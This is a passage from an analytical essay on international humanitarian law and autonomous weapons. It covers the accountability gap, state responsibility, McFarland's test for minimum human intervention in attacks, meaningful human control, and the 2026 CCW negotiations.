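Crootof argues that there may sometimes be no guilty person. For example, an armed underwater vehicle that patrols a set region and attacks anything it identifies as an enemy warship might sink a cruise ship. War crimes require someone to act wilfully, which lawyers usually take to mean intentionally or recklessly. If nobody meant to sink the ship or was reckless about it, nobody is criminally liable, and this absence of liability is called the accountability gap.

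The gap is wider at the International Criminal Court. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge for most crimes, and recklessness is not enough. In the *Katanga* case, the judges interpreted knowledge of a consequence as "virtual certainty" that it will occur. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), Bo has argued that this strict reading entrenches the gap.

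McFarland denies that there is an accountability gap. In a passage McDougall quotes, he argues that if nobody could take sufficient precautions to ensure that the weapon would strike only lawful targets, using it was itself illegal. If people did take those precautions, they exercised control over the weapon, and that control "would bridge any accountability gap". According to the publisher's summary, the chapter *Accountability* in McFarland (2020) also begins by rejecting the idea that autonomy would create a gap.

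McDougall isn't persuaded. She imagines a weapon that has passed legal review and thorough testing, and that everyone uses as intended, but that does something nobody predicted and unlawfully kills civilians before anyone can stop it. In her view, the law doesn't require a weapon to be perfect before an army may use it, and no testing can cover every case. So the deployment could be lawful, and the operator could lack the guilty mind needed for a war crime.

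I think McDougall is right about this case. An officer who tests the weapon, limits where it goes and takes every feasible precaution has exercised control, but for that very reason has committed no crime when the weapon kills a civilian. In McFarland's other situation, using a weapon without sufficient precautions breaches IHL, but there may be no punishable crime there either, because a careless or even reckless breach is not necessarily one that the International Criminal Court can punish.

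The scanning example suggests that the gap depends heavily on how accurate the weapon is. With a 1% false-match rate and 999 innocent people, the chance of no false matches is about 1 in 23,000, if the errors are independent. A commander who knew this and still let the weapon kill everyone it matched would be virtually certain that it would kill civilians, without knowing which ones. McDougall thinks there would be a good chance of convicting someone of wilful killing or murder in a similar case, where an operator sends a weapon with known failings into an area full of civilians. If the false-match rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of killing an innocent person on that mission would be about 1%, so a commander could not be virtually certain of it.

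Over 1,000 such missions, the better weapon would still kill about ten innocent people. Each commander could say that such a death was very unlikely on any one mission. Only the people who adopted the weapon for the whole army could expect the ten deaths, and they took part in none of the attacks. That expectation alone may not justify prosecuting them, since the generals of every air force know that it will sometimes misidentify a target, and we don't treat them as murderers. As of Bo's 2025 reply, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon, so the courts hadn't had to deal with this.

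Heller accepts that the gap exists but doesn't think it counts against autonomous weapons. A soldier who honestly mistakes a car for a tank isn't a war criminal either, and Heller says the gap is a concern only if it is larger than the one armies already have with human soldiers. Bo replies that we shouldn't treat the existing gap as inevitable, and that the comparison is unsound because people and software produce many errors together. A person may choose bad training data, the software may misidentify someone as a result, and an officer may then trust the software too much. Bo expects the law to shift towards punishing failures to supervise, and towards a focus on what risks people could foresee and understand. Heller's argument is stronger on whether the gap is a reason to ban these weapons. But Bo's point matters more for McFarland's method, since a lawyer who calls the whole chain a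 "mistake" will stop looking for the person who made the avoidable error.

Some lawyers would create new offences for people higher up. Geoffrey Corn suggests applying them to the officials who procure and field the weapon, and Neha Jain to the commander who authorises its use in an operation. These proposals fit McFarland's account well because those people make the general decisions. McDougall observes that the offences would still require someone to have taken too little care, so they wouldn't cover her careful officer. She concludes that accountability is the wrong basis for deciding whether to restrict these weapons, because states can amend criminal law if they want to close the gap.

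### Whether the state is responsible

A state can be responsible for a breach of international law without any individual being guilty of a crime. McDougall finds no convincing argument that autonomous weapons raise unique problems for state responsibility, and Pacholska agrees. The state remains responsible through the commander, who has to authorise the weapon's use in accordance with IHL.

Pacholska locates the difficulty in IHL itself. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack on civilians that results from an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction. Some read the rule as purely objective. Others think that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, and the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission took a similar view in 2005. On the second reading, the villagers at the base might have no claim against the state even in the version where human sentries made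 the mistake.

Pacholska suggests that future weapons able to change their own rules beyond a set framework be treated as agents of the state, much like its organs. Under McFarland's account, this is unnecessary because soldiers and officials chose the weapon and put it to use. The suggestion also brings back the idea of the weapon as an agent, if only as a legal fiction.

Crootof proposes a new category of "war torts", which would make states answer for serious violations of IHL that autonomous weapons cause, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. Crootof compares this with the growth of tort law during the Industrial Revolution to deal with injuries from machines, and argues for strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. This would help the villagers far more than a search for a guilty programmer. But Crootof admits that states seem to have little interest in creating effective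 international tort liability.

Accountability takes up 48 pages of the 2020 book, more than weapons law and targeting law together. McFarland finds that autonomy would not greatly affect the law of state responsibility, but that this law is unlikely to be enough to restrain violations. The chapter then uses a case study of a war crime within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction to examine how autonomy affects the crime's material and mental elements. Westphal calls the case study "appropriately abstract". McFarland also surveys tort and administrative law, and ends with weapons reviews, which he values as a way of holding people to account in advance, though he acknowledges that a complex autonomous machine is technically challenging to review. A reviewer can demand to know the false-match rate before the weapon has killed anyone, but also has to find out what sort of crowd the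 developers measured it on.

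## How to judge how much human intervention an attack needs

A weapons review is finished before any attack begins, so it leaves open what the people running an attack must be able to see and do while it is under way. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), McFarland approaches this question by separating two aspects of control over weapons. The first is operating the weapon directly, such as by assessing a target, aiming or pulling a trigger. The second is everything else a state does to keep force within the law, such as reviewing weapons, training soldiers, vetting targets and writing rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire. McFarland uses "human intervention" only for direct operation, because that is what autonomous technology displaces.

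The distinction helps test the claims of both governments and their critics. A government can point to its lawyers and training courses even when nobody could have stopped a particular attack, and a critic can be right that nobody touched the weapon for an hour even when the state kept control of it.

### Enough information and enough influence

No IHL treaty mentions autonomous weapons or states how far a person must intervene in an attack. McFarland therefore infers the minimum from the duties that people already have, such as the precautions in Article 57. To carry out these duties in practice, according to McFarland, people need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough power to change what the weapon does when circumstances change. For example, an officer supervising an attack needs both a video feed that shows when to abort it and a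 way to do so.

The wording of Article 57 may leave a loophole. It requires an attack to be cancelled "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, so an army might argue that leaving out the video link frees its officers from this duty, because they receive no information about the target. McFarland's version of the test makes this hard to argue, since it measures intervention against the obligations that people "normally bear" in an operation. Article 57 also governs the choice of weapon, so an officer who could have used a weapon with a video link would need a reason for using one without.

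Armies have never supervised all their weapons constantly, though a strict reading of these duties might seem to demand it. Crews cannot steer every missile in flight, and mines may lie unattended for a long time. McFarland adds that autonomy can reduce both the need and the opportunity to intervene without making an unlawful result more likely. He suggests treating the requirement for intervention as risk management. Someone firing a manual weapon has to operate it lawfully, whereas the person responsible for an autonomous one watches for developments that would "unacceptably increase the risk" of a violation and responds to them.

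McFarland describes three risks as specific to these weapons. Complex control software may behave in unexpected ways. Automated systems tend to fail in conditions that their developers did not prepare them for. A weapon may also have a "runaway failure", in which it malfunctions and nobody can intervene. Suppose an update makes the software classify every white truck as military. Every munition with that update will keep making the same mistake until it runs out of targets or somebody stops it, whereas a pilot misled by glare makes only one mistake.

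The word "unacceptably" is imprecise because IHL gives no figure for acceptable risk. McFarland's approach also fits poorly with Article 57, which does not let an attacker skip a feasible precaution because the danger is already low. If an army could cheaply add a video link to a fairly safe weapon, a risk manager might leave it out, while a lawyer reading Article 57 might insist on it. The approach is more convincing as a way to find out which precautions matter than as a reason to omit one.

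### A warship and a road near a town

Suppose a warship in the open sea has its Phalanx gun on the automatic setting. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 67 seconds, and one flying three times as fast arrives in 22. The crew has little time to intervene, but it also needs little more information. An incoming missile is a military object with no civilians on board, and that won't change before it arrives. The crew can check for nearby airliners before switching the gun on and can switch it off when the danger passes. That may well be enough under McFarland's test. It might not be enough if the ship were moored beside an airport, because civilian aircraft would keep entering the gun's field of fire.

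Suppose an officer sends a munition to circle above a road outside a town for two hours and attack military trucks. The officer has checked the road, but an hour later families may be leaving the town along it. A vehicle's status can also change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

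To see how much the length of the search matters, suppose a civilian vehicle that resembles an army truck comes along every half hour on average, and the software mistakes one in twenty of these vehicles for a real target.

| How the officer uses the munition | Chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle |
|---|---|
| Two-hour search, nobody checking | 18% |
| Two-hour search, an operator catching nine mistakes in ten | 2% |
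| Ten-minute search, nobody checking | 1.7% |

A time limit set before launch therefore does about as much good here as a person watching throughout. But the figures hold only if mistakes are independent, which they would not be after the faulty update. The figures also leave out bystanders. Even if the munition correctly identifies an army truck, the truck may be passing a school, and somebody has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive. The officer can judge that much more reliably for the next ten minutes than for the next two hours. So the longer search needs either a live link and someone who can use it, or an area that the army has good reason to think civilians will stay out of.

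### Meaningful human control

Diplomats have discussed this problem since about 2013 as "meaningful human control", a standard that almost everyone can support because its meaning is unsettled. In the 2018 post on the ICRC blog, McFarland reads it as using "whatever measures are necessary, whether human or technical" to keep an operation within the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. That may or may not require a person "in the loop", who approves each attack, or "on the loop", who supervises and can stop it. When a reader asked what was meaningful about control through software, he answered that people should judge the combined effect of live inputs, programming and any other means. Wood (2025) also holds that control doesn't have to be live.

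This follows from McFarland's argument that programmed control is human control, and the ten-minute search is an example. However, the 2018 definition requires measures that "ensure" a lawful result, which no measures can do for any weapon, manual or autonomous. The 2022 article's discussion of managing risk is more realistic. It also gives live intervention a clearer purpose, since a person who can stop the weapon protects against failures the developers did not foresee.

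Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini give people more definite jobs. They argue that a human must act as a fail-safe who prevents a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, as the bearer of accountability, and as the moral agent who makes decisions about life and death. McFarland's test covers much of the fail-safe role, and his reply to the accountability gap addresses the second. But he asks whether a job gets done, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to do it. They could reasonably ask who would stop the munition if it malfunctioned three minutes into the ten-minute search. McFarland could correctly answer that the short search limits the damage, but the munition could still harm people on the road before the search ended.

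A human fail-safe helps only if the human can really choose otherwise. Research on human–machine interaction casts doubt on this, and a January 2025 brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, finds that working with AI can alter operators' capacity to choose. The staff who approved Lavender's nominations in about 20 seconds had the formal power to refuse them. In the road example, if the operator gets used to software that is nearly always right and starts catching only half its mistakes, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in a two-hour search rises from 2% to nearly 10%. The ten-minute limit still works because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

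This evidence supports McFarland's refusal to treat having a person in the loop as valuable in itself. It also makes the 2022 test harder to pass than it looks. An operator may have the necessary information and controls and still be unable to meet a legal duty, because the software has already shaped how the operator interprets the screen. Anyone applying the test should therefore measure how often operators overrule the system when it is wrong, not just confirm that they could.

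### Trust and control

Engineers tend to describe the relationship between soldiers and AI in terms of trust, and lawyers in terms of control. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* (published online in 2023), McFarland considers how the two fit together. He uses a model by Jacovi and colleagues in which a person trusts an AI system to keep a kind of contract, for instance to classify a target as military or civilian and explain why. The person's trust is warranted if it matches the system's ability to keep the contract.

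McFarland finds two views of trust and control in research on how organisations are run, though he is cautious about applying them to machines. One is that they are substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee more can supervise less, and the other is that they reinforce each other. McFarland proposes that the law set limits on a system without intruding too far into how developers meet them, and that designers ensure operators never have to trust the system beyond those limits. The officer who allows a ten-minute search controls where and when the munition may attack, and trusts the software to tell trucks apart during that time.

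This division of labour is sensible over the open sea, where the limits can be tight. Near a town, the officer would also need test results from similar roads. McFarland accepts that the law would have to state its limits in terms that suit this kind of trust, which would also affect weapons reviews and accountability.

### Dignity and public conscience

A weapon that passed all these tests might still be objectionable. In the 2018 post, McFarland lists arguments for human involvement that do not depend on keeping control. Autonomous attacks might erode the dignity of the people they target. They might offend the principles of humanity and the "dictates of the public conscience", which are part of the law of war and cover cases that no treaty does. They might also make a country's leaders readier to go to war by sparing its own soldiers. McFarland does not say whether he finds these arguments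 persuasive. He suggests that if they are, states could recognise a minimum level of human involvement as a separate requirement "rather than conflating it with questions about control".

Amoroso and Tamburrini's third role, the moral agent, belongs here. Keeping it separate makes the argument easier to assess, because better software would not answer it. The argument would also apply to fewer weapons. When a ship's gun fires at a missile, no one's dignity is at stake, so the argument gives no reason to put a person between the ship's radar and its gun.

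Heller's point about the torpedo is a problem for the dignity argument too, because ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. Defenders can reply that a gunner who shells a trench at least decided to attack the group inside, whereas nobody chooses the group that a searching munition finds. This difference is real but seems to be one of degree, and it doesn't depend on whether the target profile describes a person or a truck with a driver.

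The ICRC's working paper proposes prohibiting systems that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. Its argument is largely about risk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. That is an argument about control, and better software could in principle weaken it. A state that wants the ban to remain justified as software improves would also need the dignity argument.

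### Where the United Nations talks stand

The main talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its group of governmental experts adopted a report containing elements for a possible instrument on these systems. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report describes such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

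In a United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair explains that a particular formation is a "specific group of targets" if personnel have picked it out themselves. If they give the system only a class of targets and it determines which ones to attack, the system still fits the description. This is close to McFarland's point that a decision becomes more general when it moves to software. The description would probably exclude the drone whose pilot locks it onto one vehicle and include the swarm near Bakhmut.

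The experts started with a more detailed text on human control than the one they adopted. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures to achieve this, including limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the adopted report with a later draft from June and finds that the experts deleted several safeguards. McFarland's test predates all these texts, so the second column below is an inference from it.

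| Safeguard in the June draft | What it would do under McFarland's test | In the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| States can adequately predict, rely on, trace and explain the system's operation | Give people enough information | Deleted |
| No use if its effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Rule out attacks whose risks nobody can manage | Deleted |
| A limit on the number of engagements | Contain a runaway failure | Deleted |
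| No substantial change to target or mission parameters without a human | Preserve people's influence over the weapon | Reported deleted |

The last entry is uncertain. A few hours before the adoption, Turkey stated that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had previously authorised, so the draft still seems to have dealt with mission parameters at that point. Negotiators may have removed the clause that evening, or some weaker wording may have survived.

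According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel defended the deletions by arguing that IHL requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information available, but does not require anyone to foresee the weapon's effects for its use to be lawful. Turkey also defended them, saying that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. McFarland's risk-based approach does not require perfect foresight either. But the responsible person can hardly manage a risk without some idea of what the weapon will do, so his test gives more support to Pakistan and to the ICRC, which had asked states to keep the deleted requirements.

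The experts also disagreed about word order. The June draft referred to "human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to link "human" to both nouns. The chair's later summary and Turkey's statement refer to "control and human judgement". Pakistan and Portugal objected that this wording could allow control without human involvement. Pakistan had earlier defined judgement as answering the legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful, and control as the ability to act on the answers, for example by halting an attack.

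McFarland's 2018 post could support either side of this dispute. If software is always a means of human control, leaving out "human" changes nothing. But the omission might matter for the same reason, since a government could say that its software supplied all the control the text required. The 2022 test is stricter because it requires people to have enough information and influence, regardless of what the software does. Pakistan's definition of control is close to the test's influence requirement.

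Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. McFarland would agree that control need not be constant. Russia went further at a preparatory meeting the following week. In the transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate accepts that human control is important but wants to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. On McFarland's account, the form of control can vary with the operation, but people must still be able to carry out their duties. Other states can't check whether this is so if each government keeps its standard to itself.

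The November review conference did not settle the matter. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that states cut back the wording during the last night as Russia objected first to "negotiate" and then also to "prohibitions and restrictions". In the early hours of 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open, and the experts will report back in 2028. Until states agree on something firmer, the case for a minimum level of intervention rests on existing IHL, as it did when McFarland wrote the 2022 article. Existing IHL does not bind all states equally. Turkey reminded the meeting that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains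 Article 57.
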